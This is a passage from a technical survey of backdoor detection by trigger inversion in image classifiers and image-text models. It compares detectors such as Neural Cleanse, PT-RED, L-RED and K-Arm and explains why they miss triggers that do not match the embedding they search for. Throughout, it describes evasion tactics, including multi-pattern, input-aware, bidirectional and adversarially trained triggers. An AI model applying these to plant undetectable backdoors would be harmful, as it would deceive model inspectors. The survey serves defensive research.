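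Xiang and colleagues tested the search on 25 classifiers trained with a chessboard trigger of norm 1.2 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1), six times as strong as the attack needed. The search recovered a faint chessboard with an average norm of about 0.10, while ordinary class pairs needed perturbations with a norm of about 1.24. Unlike enlarging a patch, which eventually hid it from Neural Cleanse, strengthening this perturbation did not help the attacker avoid detection, because the network also responded to a weak copy.

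#### From 90 perturbations to one p-value

The detector converts each size into its reciprocal, $r_{st}=1/d(v_{st})$, so that suspiciously small perturbations become large values. It then models the ordinary pairs with a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long right tail. If there is one target class, at most $K-1$ pairs can belong to the attack, so the method leaves out the $K-1$ largest reciprocals. On CIFAR-10 it fits the curve to the other 81, with a correction for the missing upper end. If $G$ is the fitted cumulative distribution, the p-value is

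$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)} .$$

With ten classes the exponent is 90, so $p$ falls below 0.05 only if an ordinary pair would exceed $r_{\max}$ less than about 0.06% of the time.

When Xiang and colleagues left the top values out of the curve fit, the detector found 23 of 25 attacks with a four-pixel trigger. It found only 12 when they fitted the curve to all 90 reciprocals, because the attacked pairs stretched a curve that was supposed to describe ordinary pairs. Tests on clean models alone would not have revealed this problem, since those models passed with either fit. With the top values left out, the detector raised no false alarms on 25 clean classifiers.

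In a later defence for people who hold the training data, Xiang and colleagues take each class $c$ in turn as the suspected target, leave out its $K-1$ reciprocals, fit the curve to the rest, and compute $1-G(r_{c,\max})^{K-1}$. The first version instead leaves out the largest values wherever they occur. The later test gives $K$ p-values, and the detector tests whether the smallest is too small to be due to chance. If the p-values were independent, the smallest of ten would have to be below about 0.005 for an overall threshold of 0.05.

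Some pairs of classes are easy to confuse without any attack. If the network already classifies many cats as dogs, the search has fewer cats left to move and stops at a smaller perturbation. PT-RED can optionally correct for this. It fits a curve to the share of moved images at each step, uses the curve to estimate how large a perturbation would have produced the initial confusion, and adds that amount to the final size. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction does nothing for classes that are very similar but rarely confused.

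#### The cost of searching every pair

PT-RED searches every ordered pair of classes, which takes $K(K-1)$ searches, while Neural Cleanse needs only $K$. But each PT-RED search uses clean images from one class, and each Neural Cleanse search uses images from $K-1$ classes. With $N$ clean images per class and $T$ steps per search, both methods need about $2NTK(K-1)$ backward passes through the network to compute gradients. On the four-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, PT-RED took 698 seconds on average and Neural Cleanse took 912, since it's harder to find one change that causes images from nine classes to be misclassified than one that does so for a single class.

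The equality depends on using the same $N$, and PT-RED can't make $N$ very small because a small perturbation can move most of a few images even for an ordinary pair. On the four-pixel attacks, detection exceeded 80% with ten images per class and levelled off above 25. A method that pools all classes can use fewer images per class, because only the total has to be large enough, and the number needed from each class falls as the number of classes grows.

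### Collateral damage

A one-to-one trigger can also move images from other classes to the target, an effect called collateral damage. Xiang and colleagues observed it with both the four-pixel trigger and the faint chessboard. When it happens, the search for a perturbation from an untouched class to the target also finds a small one, close in size to the one for the true pair. A single one-to-one attack can thus produce several extreme values, so PT-RED leaves out $K-1$ values instead of one when it fits the curve for ordinary pairs.

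It also makes the source class hard to identify. With the chessboard trigger, PT-RED found the correct target class in all 25 classifiers but identified the wrong source class in two. In every such error, with either trigger, the classifier assigned more than 88% of triggered images from the wrongly identified class to the target class. An inspector may reasonably count these as correct detections, since images from that class were also at risk.

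A detector that wrongly assumes every class is a source can still find a backdoor if the attack also affects classes the attacker didn't choose as sources. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs*, Xiang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on nine attacks, each with one source class, one target class, and a visible object as the trigger. It detected two, with a butterfly and a tennis ball as triggers, where one small patch moved most classes to the target. An attacker can prevent this by training the network to ignore the trigger on other classes.

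### Narrowing the patch search: TABOR, ABS and K-Arm

Neural Cleanse returns a mask for every class, even for classes with no backdoor, because its optimiser always produces a result. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) centres its criticism on this. A small mask causes a false alarm if the model is clean. In a backdoored model, the mask can point to the wrong class, or to the right class with a patch that barely overlaps the attacker's.

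TABOR keeps the formula of Neural Cleanse and adds penalties to the objective for masks that are large, scattered, away from the edge of the image or on top of its main features. It also looks for outliers using a new measure of trigger quality instead of mask size. Guo and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse almost completely fails when a trigger's size, shape and position vary, and that TABOR does much better. Wang and colleagues had not found this problem in their own tests with noisy squares, triangles and checkerboards.

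The penalties help only if the attacker uses the kind of trigger they favour. Guo and colleagues consider simple shapes in the corners of images, arguing that a patch in the middle might cover, for example, the number on a speed-limit sign. But the classic examples of plausible triggers, glasses on a face and a sticker on a stop sign, are not in the corners.

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) looks for suspicious neurons before it searches for a trigger. As *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes it, ABS feeds in clean images, raises the activation of internal neurons, and checks whether this consistently pushes the prediction towards one class. It then optimises a trigger that strongly activates the neurons that do this, and reports a backdoor if the trigger causes the expected misclassification. ABS can find both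 all-to-one and one-to-one backdoors without searching every pair of source and target classes.

ABS is unlikely to find the trigger if its first step picks the wrong neurons. In one backdoored model from the TrojAI competition, the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th, but ABS built its triggers from the top ten. Shen and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 69% for ABS over the first four rounds of the competition.

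Their own method, K-Arm, avoids making a final choice early. It treats the inspection as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown odds. There is one arm for each target class, with all other classes as sources, and one for each ordered pair of source and target classes. For $K$ classes this makes $K+K(K-1)=K^2$ arms, or 529 for a model with 23 classes.

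K-Arm first screens out some arms to save time. It then gives each remaining arm two short rounds of optimisation, using a mask and a pattern as in Neural Cleanse. After that, it optimises one arm per round, favouring arms whose trigger is small or has been shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so an arm with a poor start can still get another turn. The procedure ends when a trigger is small enough or time runs out.

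The search for the true target's trigger starts poorly often enough to matter. In one 14-class model, that trigger was still larger than most others after ten steps, so a shortcut that kept only the five smallest triggers discarded it. Wang and colleagues had used essentially the same shortcut to speed up Neural Cleanse. The shortcut averaged 58% accuracy on the TrojAI training models. Shen and colleagues report that K-Arm's accuracy was 31% better than Neural Cleanse's and 20% better than ABS's.

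K-Arm is also meant to distinguish backdoors from natural resemblance between classes. In one clean TrojAI model, a small pattern caused class 4 signs to be classified as class 20 because it resembled the symbol in the middle of the class 20 sign. A pattern of similar size caused class 20 signs to be classified as class 4. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction, so K-Arm searches for a trigger in each direction and compares their sizes. An attacker could therefore make backdoors look like a natural resemblance by planting them in both directions between two classes. The method deals with triggers of limited size, and Shen and colleagues leave colour filters and other large changes to future work.

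### L-RED: learning the source classes during the search

PT-RED makes no assumption about the source classes but needs many searches and a fair number of clean images. Pooling the classes reduces both, but it fails when some of the pooled classes aren't sources. *L-RED* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) also searches for an added perturbation, but it runs one search per target class and determines which source classes to concentrate on as part of that search.

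They give each possible source class $s$ a weight $w_s$, with the weights adding up to 1. If $q_{st}(v)$ is the share of class $s$ that the perturbation sends to class $t$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{v,\,w}\ \lVert v\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s\ne t}w_s\,q_{st}(v)\ge\pi .$$

The search begins with $v=0$ and equal weights. It alternates between a small step in $v$ and an update of the weights,

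$$w_s\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(q_{st}(v)/T\big),$$

where $T$ is minus the logarithm of the current weighted share of moved images. Early on, with a weighted share of 10%, $T$ is 2.3. A class with 30% of its images moved then gets only 1.14 times the weight of a class with none moved. When the weighted share reaches 80%, $T$ is 0.22, and a class at 95% gets about 18 times the weight of a class at 30%. The search thus commits to a source class only gradually. If it put all its weight on whichever class led after the first step, it could spend the rest of its time on a pair with no backdoor.

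The outlier test resembles the one in PT-RED. It fits a Gamma distribution to the reciprocal sizes of all classes except the most extreme and computes $1-G(r_{\max})^K$.

The researchers tested L-RED on ten clean classifiers and on 60 CIFAR-10 attacks that used additive triggers and one, three or nine source classes. With eight clean images per class, it found every attack and raised no false alarms. With two per class, it found 56 and raised one false alarm. A version with all weights equal found all 20 attacks with nine source classes but only four of the 20 with one source class. PT-RED, also with eight images per class, found 29 of the 60 attacks and raised three false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PT-RED, which was never claimed to work with so few images, but an inspector may have no more than that.

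L-RED saves the most time over PT-RED when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, L-RED took less than three hours with one clean image per class, while the researchers estimated several days for PT-RED.

### A separate search for visible objects

A tennis ball in the corner of a photograph changes the pixels far more than a faint chessboard pattern does, so searching for the smallest added perturbation isn't a natural way to find it. Neural Cleanse and PT-RED fix how many images the trigger must move to the target class, then measure the trigger's size. Xiang and colleagues' detector for visible objects instead fixes the size and measures how many images the trigger can move to that class.

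For each pair of source and target classes, the method places a square at a chosen spot in every clean source image and optimises only the pixels inside it. On a 32 by 32 image it repeats this for squares 3 to 7 pixels wide, which makes 450 searches for ten classes. The statistic for each pair is the share of source images that the best pattern causes the classifier to label as the target, averaged over the five sizes. A large value for any pair signals a backdoor. Neural Cleanse often fails when it tries to find the trigger's shape and colours at the same time, and this method avoids that joint search by keeping the mask fixed.

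The square can be in the wrong place because an attacker who wants an object to look natural has to vary its position from picture to picture, so the network learns to respond to it anywhere. The square can be smaller than the real object because the network responds to just part of the object. When the researchers cropped their objects to 64% of the original size, between 40% and 96% of the triggered images were still classified as the target class, depending on the attack.

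They tested the detector on nine attacks in five datasets, with triggers that included a rainbow, bullet holes and sunglasses. For every dataset, the backdoored model's statistic was far above the clean model's, and any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones. The highest-scoring pair was always the attacker's. Three further attacks that used all other classes as sources also stood out clearly. Since the method compares one number with a fixed threshold, it doesn't need many ordinary classes to define what is normal.

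The search works only if the attacker varied the object's position in the training images. When Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier with a butterfly always in the bottom left corner, the trigger worked on 99.7% of test images when placed there, 47.8% when placed one row higher, and 4.1% when placed at random. They consider a fixed position a poor choice for an attacker because a slight misalignment would make the attack fail. But many experiments fix the position, and an attacker who edits digital files could do the same. A search confined to the opposite corner could easily miss such a trigger.

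### Two classes: testing whether a perturbation transfers

An outlier test doesn't work for a classifier with two classes, such as "healthy" and "diseased", because there are only two statistics and neither can be an outlier relative to the other. A fixed threshold on trigger size also fails, because ordinary sizes depend on the data. In their work on two-class problems, Xiang and colleagues found that a mask-size threshold that suited 32 by 32 images didn't suit 96 by 96 images, where all masks tended to be larger.

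An alternative is to measure expected transferability. The inspector takes a single clean image and finds the smallest perturbation they can that changes its predicted class. They then add the same perturbation to other images from the first image's original class and count how many of those predictions also change. In a clean model, a perturbation made for one image usually changes few of the others. In a backdoored model, the perturbation may be close to the trigger, in which case it changes the others as well.

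More exactly, let $X$ and $Y$ be two independent random images of the same class. $Y$ is transferable from $X$ if some near-minimal perturbation for $X$ also changes the prediction for $Y$. Expected transferability, ET, is the probability of this. Let $P_{\mathrm{MT}}$ be the probability that the perturbations transfer in both directions, and $P_{\mathrm{NT}}$ the probability that they transfer in neither. The remaining cases transfer one way only, and by symmetry half of them go from $X$ to $Y$. Therefore

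$$\mathrm{ET}=P_{\mathrm{MT}}+\tfrac12\,(1-P_{\mathrm{MT}}-P_{\mathrm{NT}})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(P_{\mathrm{MT}}-P_{\mathrm{NT}}).$$

ET exceeds one half exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than transfer in neither direction, and the detector uses one half as its threshold for every dataset and network. The equation is a theorem. For clean models, Xiang and colleagues prove that ET falls below one half in a simplified setting with a linear classifier, and they support the general case with experiments. They also prove that ET equals 1 if the trigger works on every image and is small enough to count as near-minimal.

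The detector estimates ET from 20 clean images per class. For each image, it repeats the search from random starting points, since different small perturbations may transfer to different images. It stops when four repetitions in a row add no new image to the set of other images whose predicted class changes. If this set contains on average 15 of the other 19 images, the estimate is 0.79 and the detector reports a backdoor.

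The test works with different embeddings, but each run searches for only one. Xiang and colleagues use the PT-RED search for additive triggers and the Neural Cleanse search for patches, and recommend running both in parallel. They tested each search only on attacks of its own kind, so we can't tell from their results how well either would find the other's triggers. The additive search found all target classes in 136 of 145 cases, and the patch search did so in 103 of 105.

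On the same 145 clean classifiers, the additive search raised no false alarms and the patch search raised 14. An inspector who followed the recommendation and rejected a model if either search reported a backdoor would have rejected about 10% of these clean models.

ET also works with more than two classes. The inspector treats all classes except the suspected target as one class and repeats the test with each class as the target. On nine classifiers with one to three backdoors, the highest ET per classifier ranged from 0.65 to 0.99, and on three clean ones it was at most 0.27. The number of backdoors doesn't matter in principle, because the inspector tests each class separately.

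### What each method assumes

The last column of the table gives the number of clean images used in the experiments, which is not always the minimum needed. "All others" means that the method is designed for attacks in which every class except the target is a source.

| Method | Embedding it searches for | What it measures | Source classes | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Patch with a soft mask | Sum of mask values | All others | Training set; test images worked about as well |
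| TABOR | Compact patch near a corner | Combined measure of trigger quality | All others | A set of test images |
| ABS | Small trigger that excites suspect neurons | Whether the trigger causes the expected misclassification | Any number | A small set |
| K-Arm | Small patch with a soft mask | Mask size, compared with the reverse direction | All others, or one | Fewer than 20 per class |
| PT-RED | Added perturbation | Euclidean norm of the perturbation | Any number | 100 per class |
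| L-RED | Added perturbation | Euclidean norm of the perturbation | Any number | 8 or 2 per class |
| Detector for visible objects | Patch in a small fixed square | Share of images moved | Any number | 9 to 200 per class |
| Expected transferability | Added perturbation or patch, in separate runs | Share of other images that one image's perturbation moves | The other class, or all others pooled | 20 per class; 1 to 3 with many classes |

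## Why a search built for one embedding misses another

An inspector can run Neural Cleanse or PT-RED correctly and still miss a backdoor, for any of four reasons. The search's formula may be unable to produce a change that activates the backdoor. If it can, the trigger may still measure no smaller, by the detector's measure of size, than the changes needed to move images into ordinary classes. The search may look for one trigger that works on every image when the attacker gave each image its own. Or it may pool images from all the other classes when the trigger works on only a few of them. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same model, and the remedies differ, so a better formula doesn't help a search that pools the wrong classes.

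### When the formula cannot produce the trigger

Suppose an attacker pastes in a mid-grey patch with the value 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the inspector searches for a single perturbation to add to every photograph. To match the patch, the perturbation must add 0.3 to a pixel that is 0.2 in one photograph and subtract 0.3 from the same pixel if it is 0.8 in another. It can't do both, and the best compromise is to add nothing, which leaves both pixels 0.3 away from the patch. Neither the patch formula nor the additive one can reproduce a trigger that warps the image.

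A search can succeed with a close imitation of the trigger, though, because networks usually respond to a range of similar changes. When Xiang and colleagues added strong noise to visible-object triggers on test images, the classifiers still usually assigned those images to the target class.

The attacker partly controls how closely a search must reconstruct the trigger. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues describe a training mode of the WaNet warping attack that teaches the network to ignore noisy versions of the trigger. They conclude that trigger inversion would have to recover the warp precisely, which is almost impossible in practice. The TrojAI teams met a similar problem with patches in object detectors, which are models that both locate and name the objects in a picture. Reese and colleagues explain that an attacker can use adversarial training to make a backdoor respond to only one specific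 pattern. A search that can't recover that pattern precisely misses the backdoor.

Xiang and colleagues see another obstacle to using their additive search on visible objects, besides the objects' large norm. The search would need to find a mask as well as a pattern, and from a poor starting point it may end with a pattern that is unrelated to the attack and covers an improbably large area.

However, in the PT-RED paper, Xiang and colleagues report a proof of concept in which a slightly generalised version of their detector also found multiplicative triggers and local patches, without knowing which kind the attacker had used. The limits described here apply to the additive search itself.

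### When the trigger looks ordinary

A working trigger is evidence of a backdoor only if it is small compared with the changes required for other classes. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which applies a backdoor detector for image classifiers to language models, explains that an ordinary class's detection statistic depends only on its natural features, while the target class's statistic depends on both its natural features and the trigger. The target class therefore stands out only if the trigger is much smaller, by the detector's own measure, than a change that imitates natural features.

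Different measures can rank the same triggers differently. The table below illustrates this with calculated values, not experimental results. It assumes a uniform mid-grey (0.5) colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and patches of pure black and white. For the last three triggers, the mask column gives the smallest soft mask that would produce the same change on this image.

| Trigger | Values changed | Sum of mask values | Euclidean norm |
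|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque 3 by 3 patch | 27 | 9 | 2.6 |
| The same patch blended in at 20% | 27 | 1.8 | 0.52 |
| One pixel brightened by 75/255 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Chessboard brightened by 3/255 | 1,536 | 12 | 0.46 |
| Colour filter that changes every value by 0.1 | 3,072 | 205 | 5.5 |

The opaque patch covers nine pixels with three values each, and every value changes by 0.5, so its norm is

$$\sqrt{27\times 0.5^2}\approx 2.6.$$

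The chessboard changes half the pixels, or 1,536 values, by 3/255 each:

$$\sqrt{1536\times (3/255)^2}\approx 0.46.$$

A detector that ranks triggers by norm therefore scores the patch as more than five times as large as the chessboard. A detector that adds up mask values scores the patch as smaller, at 9 compared with 12 for the chessboard.

The norm squares each change before adding, so a few strong changes raise it more than many weak ones. Xiang and colleagues also allow the sum of absolute changes as a measure, and this reverses the order again, with 13.5 for the patch and 18.1 for the chessboard.

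Detection depends on how these sizes compare with ordinary ones. In the PT-RED experiment with chessboard triggers, the norm for ordinary pairs of classes was about 1.24. A chessboard with a norm of 0.46 would be suspiciously small by comparison. A patch with a norm of 2.6 would be about twice the ordinary size, so the outlier test, which looks for unusually small norms, would not flag it.

PT-RED would probably not return the patch, because it stops as soon as it has changed the classification of enough images. An ordinary faint perturbation can do that long before the search has built up anything as strong as the patch. Switching to a measure that favours patches wouldn't help at that point, because the search has already found a different perturbation. It could still succeed if the network responds to a weak copy of the patch, which at a fifth of its strength would have a norm of 0.52,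 close to that of the chessboard.

Reese and colleagues remark that colour filters break the assumption of a compact trigger. Filters are also large by both measures. In the table, a filter that shifts every value by 0.1 (about 25 brightness levels) has a mask size of 205, nearly 23 times the patch's, and a norm twice the patch's. A real filter also mixes the colour channels, so neither formula reproduces it exactly, and a search could fail for that reason too.

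An attacker who edits image files isn't limited to patch triggers. Still, there is some reason to assume a patch. Reese and colleagues note that most backdoors in object detectors use patches, which someone can attach to a physical object.

Attackers can also make a trigger look ordinary on purpose. Wang and colleagues describe a label-smoothed attack, designed to evade trigger inversion, that uses several patterns. One pattern alone doesn't reliably send an image to the target class, but all of them together do. Neural Cleanse searches for a change that moves more than 99% of the images, so it would have to find the patterns together, and their sizes add up. Four opaque 3 by 3 patches have a total mask size of 36, not far below the 40 to 60 for ordinary classes in the earlier ten-class example.

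Yang and colleagues add a penalty to a detector's objective that discourages the optimiser from using features natural to the class under test, so that the trigger's contribution stands out more. They designed the penalty for use with existing detectors and leave the rest of each algorithm unchanged, so PT-RED with the penalty still searches for an added perturbation.

### Why the failure is not symmetrical

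Neural Cleanse has a better chance of finding a chessboard than PT-RED has of finding a patch, because a soft mask can be very faint and cover the whole image. To imitate the chessboard, the optimiser can set the pattern to white and the mask to about 0.024 at every second pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel is 0.5 from white, so moving it 2.4% of the way brightens it by about 3/255. Over 512 pixels, the mask values add up to about 12.

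The imitation is approximate. A black pixel brightens by six levels instead of three, and a light grey one (0.75) by only one and a half. A white pixel doesn't change, just as it wouldn't under the real chessboard. Every change is in the right place and the right direction, which may be enough for the network to respond. If the network also responds to a chessboard of one level instead of three, the required mask shrinks to about 4, less than half the size of the patch.

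An additive search can use clipping to imitate a white or black patch, but on varied images it must change all 27 values by 1. The perturbation then has a norm of $\sqrt{27}$, or about 5.2, more than four times that of an ordinary perturbation in the PT-RED experiment. Clipping doesn't help with a patch of intermediate values. The search might still come close if the source class's images are much alike where the patch goes, such as aeroplanes against an even sky, because the patch then changes every image by similar amounts.

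The tests in *MM-BD* mostly agree with this. PT-RED was generally ineffective against patches and blended triggers, though it did somewhat better on the blended patch than on the opaque ones, as expected from their norms of 0.52 and 2.6. However, Neural Cleanse did detect global additive triggers when the attack had several source classes.

Neural Cleanse should easily find a single bright pixel, since a soft mask of size 0.6 is enough to imitate it, but Wang and colleagues report that it failed on this trigger. The optimiser can evidently miss a trigger even when the formula covers it and the size measure makes it look tiny. It has to settle on one pixel out of 1,024 while also adjusting the colours, and the warning about poor starting points may apply here too.

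The patch search's advantage also depends on its mask being soft, because a search that pastes an opaque square of fixed size can't spread a faint pattern over the whole image.

### Changing the trigger and nothing else

Most comparisons of detectors vary several things at once, such as the trigger, the number of altered training images and the attack success rate. An experiment on image-text models comes closer to varying the trigger alone. These models, such as CLIP, convert pictures and captions into vectors in a shared space. They can classify a picture by finding the class name whose vector is closest to the picture's.

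Since any phrase can serve as a class name, an inspector can't search every possible target. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, therefore start by guessing the target. They optimise one perturbation that disturbs the predictions for many images without aiming at a particular class. They then choose the class whose share of the predictions rises most:

$$\hat{t}=\arg\max_{y}\big(P_{\text{perturbed}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big).$$

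InverTune assumes that a backdoored model classifies disturbed images as the attacker's target class more often than chance. Once it has a target, it searches for a trigger using a mask and a pattern, much as Neural Cleanse does, and retrains the neurons that respond to that trigger.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *GARD* that InverTune guesses the target class using a local patch, and they tested whether this matters. They started with a model backdoored by BadCLIP, an attack that uses a small patch as its trigger, with "banana" as the target class. InverTune's patch sent 76.34% of the test images to "banana", so it identified the right class. They then built a second model with the same target and settings, but used a perturbation spread over the whole image as the trigger. The new backdoor worked on 93.77% of triggered images, but InverTune's patch sent 72.95% of the images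 to "screen" and hardly any to "banana".

Both runs used the same target and defence, so the wrong answer must come from the trigger's structure. The share of images sent to "screen" is almost as high as the share that had correctly gone to "banana", so an inspector who saw only the second result would have had no reason to doubt it.

A further comparison shows that InverTune failed at identifying the target class. When it continued with the wrong class, "screen", the backdoor still worked on 72.62% of triggered images after the repair. When the researchers supplied the correct class, "banana", and changed nothing else, the figure fell to 3.45%, with the same accuracy on clean images. The later steps could therefore handle a global trigger given the right class, even though they use a mask and penalize its size. This fits the argument that a soft mask can imitate a global pattern, although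 the retraining may also work with a poor imitation.

The same thing happened with BadVision, another attack with a global trigger, whose target was "mushroom". InverTune's patch raised the share of "maraca" from 0.126% to 8.680%, while "mushroom" rose only from 0.296% to 1.012%. Here the low share of "maraca", the winning class, might at least have made an inspector suspicious.

In *GARD*, Wang and colleagues also tried both kinds of probe on both kinds of backdoor. They changed each of 256 clean images to move the model's internal representation of it as far as possible from the original, without using the trigger or the target. One probe was a faint perturbation of the whole image, and the other an opaque square in the centre. Both backdoors had "mushroom" as their target, and the table ranks it among the 1,000 classes by how much its average probability rose.

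| Backdoor | Rank of target with whole-image probe | Rank of target with patch probe |
|---|---|---|
| BadVision (global trigger) | 1 | 218 |
| BadCLIP (small patch) | 147 | 1 |

The square probe was twice as wide as BadCLIP's trigger and in a different place, yet it still made the target class rank first. So the probe's size and position mattered far less than whether it was a patch.

Unlike in the comparison of Neural Cleanse with PT-RED, each probe here fails on the other's kind of trigger, as one would expect when one trigger is an opaque square and the other is a perturbation with a cap on each change. The results are uneven again when Wang and colleagues use the probes for repair, by training the model to represent a disturbed image like the clean original. After training on clean data alone, BadVision still worked on 73.87% of triggered images and BadCLIP on 99.90%. Adding only the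 patch probe cut BadCLIP, whose trigger is a patch, to 0.31%, and helped somewhat against BadVision's global trigger, cutting it to 36.63%. Adding only the whole-image probe cut BadVision to 0.97% but left BadCLIP at 99.84%. With both probes, each backdoor worked on less than 1% of triggered images.

These results are the cleanest evidence here that a mismatch in the trigger's structure can by itself mislead a search, though they come from a handful of image-text models and concern backdoor removal rather than detection.

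### When no single trigger works on every image

Neural Cleanse and PT-RED both look for one change that causes misclassification on many images. Varying a trigger object's position between images doesn't defeat them, because the network learns to respond to it anywhere. The search is likely to fail only if no common change activates the backdoor.

In the input-aware attack that Wang and colleagues tested in *MM-BD*, the attacker trains the classifier together with the network that makes the triggers, and penalises any trigger that also works on other images. This removes the single trigger that works on many images, which trigger inversion looks for.

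If the search could use a different change for each image, it would find small changes for every class, even in a clean model, so a small change would no longer be evidence of a backdoor.

Warping changes pixel values differently in each image, but the attacker can apply the same displacement field to all of them. A search over displacement fields could therefore still look for one trigger common to all images. A search built for another embedding may miss the warp because its formula for applying a trigger cannot represent one. Training the network to ignore approximate warps can also make the trigger harder to find.

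### When the search pools classes the trigger does not affect

A search that treats every other class as a source can fail even with the right embedding function. Suppose there are ten equally large classes, and a patch works perfectly on one source class and on no other. When Neural Cleanse tests the true target, it pools images from the other nine classes, and the attacker's patch causes only 11% of them to be classified as the target. To raise that to more than 99%, the optimiser has to find a change that also works on the other eight classes. The resulting mask is about as large as it would be without a backdoor.

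A patch that also moves images from other classes is easier to find, but it has to move many of them. Moving half the images in each of the other eight classes would still bring the total to only 56% of the pool.

An object that looks innocent in every class is hard to find, so attackers who use visible objects often have a practical reason to choose few source classes. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a bird in flight, which looks natural in pictures with sky but not in an underwater scene.

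PT-RED's pairwise search avoids the problem, but on the larger datasets Wang and colleagues ran a version that needs less computation, which pools the source classes and searches once per target class. Their patch attack on TinyImageNet had ten source classes out of 199 possible, so a trigger confined to those classes would move only 5% of the pooled images to the target class. If this version of PT-RED misses such an attack, the cause could be the embedding, the pooling or both. Neural Cleanse pools the classes in the same way, so if it finds an attack that the pooled PT-RED misses, pooling alone can't explain the miss.

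## Test results when detector and embedding do not match

Two studies with shared authors at Penn State tested Neural Cleanse and PT-RED on the same standard triggers. Both found that PT-RED, which searches for an added perturbation, misses opaque patches. Their results differ on whether Neural Cleanse, which searches for a patch, misses single-pixel and blended triggers.

### How the researchers ran the tests

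*MM-BD*, which compares detectors, exists in two versions. In the earlier one, *Universal Post-Training Backdoor Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) planted each of the five standard test triggers in CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each trigger, they trained ten classifiers with one source class and ten with all nine other classes as sources. They also trained 20 clean classifiers. The final version reports results as percentages. The caption of its main table gives 30 models per attack, but its text gives ten. A rate such as 96.7% could come from 30 models or from three runs on each of ten models.

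Yang and colleagues presented the other study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained ten backdoored models for each attack and ten clean ones. They ran every detector five times on each model because the searches start from random points, so their rates are shares of 50 runs. To make the attacks hard to detect, they used the lowest poisoning rate that still gave an attack success rate of about 90%.

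Both studies count a detection as successful only if the detector flags the model and identifies the right target class. On CIFAR-10, both gave Neural Cleanse ten clean images per class and PT-RED 100. Both used the older detectors as baselines for the researchers' own new method, which is a reason for some caution. However, Wang and colleagues gave several baselines an advantage by choosing the thresholds that produced the baselines' best results.

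### The results in *MM-BD*

The table gives the counts from the earlier version, each out of ten. The number before each slash is for attacks with nine source classes, and the number after it is for attacks with one source class.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | ABS | PT-RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard (additive) | 10 / 4 | 8 / 4 | 7 / 2 | 10 / 10 |
| 1-pixel (additive) | 3 / 2 | 8 / 7 | 6 / 4 | 10 / 9 |
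| BadNet (patch of noise) | 10 / 8 | 7 / 6 | 10 / 8 | 0 / 1 |
| Unicolor (patch of one colour) | 7 / 9 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 7 | 1 / 1 |
| Blend (patch at 20% opacity) | 3 / 3 | 9 / 7 | 8 / 7 | 7 / 4 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged, of 20 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

PT-RED's results are the clearest case of embedding mismatch. It found 39 of 40 additive triggers but only 3 of 40 opaque patches. Neural Cleanse found 34 of the 40 patches, 14 of 20 chessboard triggers, 5 of 20 single-pixel triggers and 6 of 20 blended triggers.

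The final version has similar figures for attacks with many source classes. Neural Cleanse found 96.7% of the BadNet patches, 36.7% of the single pixels and 33.3% of the blended triggers. PT-RED found all the single pixels and 13.3% of the BadNet patches.

Although TABOR searches for patches, it found more additive triggers (27 of 40) than patches (18 of 40). Wang and colleagues attribute its weak results to its extra penalties on the mask. Those penalties can't fully explain the results, because TABOR did worst on the single-colour patches, which were small, compact and near the edge of the image, as the penalties favour. TABOR's six penalty weights also need tuning. The researchers set them so that TABOR would detect most of the BadNet attacks with many source classes, then kept the same weights for the other CIFAR-10 attacks.

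ABS did well on BadNet patches and blended triggers and flagged only one clean model. But Wang and colleagues picked its threshold knowing which models had backdoors, information an inspector would not have. They also tried PT-RED and ABS together, counting a model as backdoored if either detector flagged it. This combination found 87 of the 100 attacks but also flagged six of the 20 clean models.

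### The results with fewer altered images

Yang and colleagues report the following rates for Neural Cleanse and PT-RED on CIFAR-10 under ordinary "dirty-label" attacks, in which the attacker changes the labels of the altered images to the target class.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse, all-to-one | Neural Cleanse, one-to-one | PT-RED, all-to-one | PT-RED, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90% | 94% | 0% | 10% |
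| Chessboard | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 1-pixel | 100% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 82% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| WaNet (warping) | 26% | 0% | 46% | 10% |
| Input-aware | 44% | 28% | 4% | 40% |
| Bpp (quantisation) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Neural Cleanse flagged clean models in 28% of runs and PT-RED in 38%.

PT-RED found almost none of the opaque BadNet patches in both studies, whether the attack had one source class or nine, and despite large differences in the number of altered images. This agrees with the calculation that an opaque patch has a larger Euclidean norm than the perturbations needed for ordinary pairs of classes.

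The opposite failure doesn't replicate. In both studies, Neural Cleanse found every all-to-one chessboard trigger on CIFAR-10, so a patch search can find at least one type of additive trigger. Its detection rate for the single-pixel trigger was 36.7% in *MM-BD* and 100% in the other study. For the blended patch, the rates were 33.3% and 82%. Abbasi and colleagues write that detectors tuned for compact patches can fail catastrophically on blended and image-specific triggers. The misses on input-aware triggers support this claim, but the evidence on blended triggers is mixed.

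### Could the disagreement be chance?

With so few models, a detection rate can be far from the one that many more models would give. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, its 95% limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

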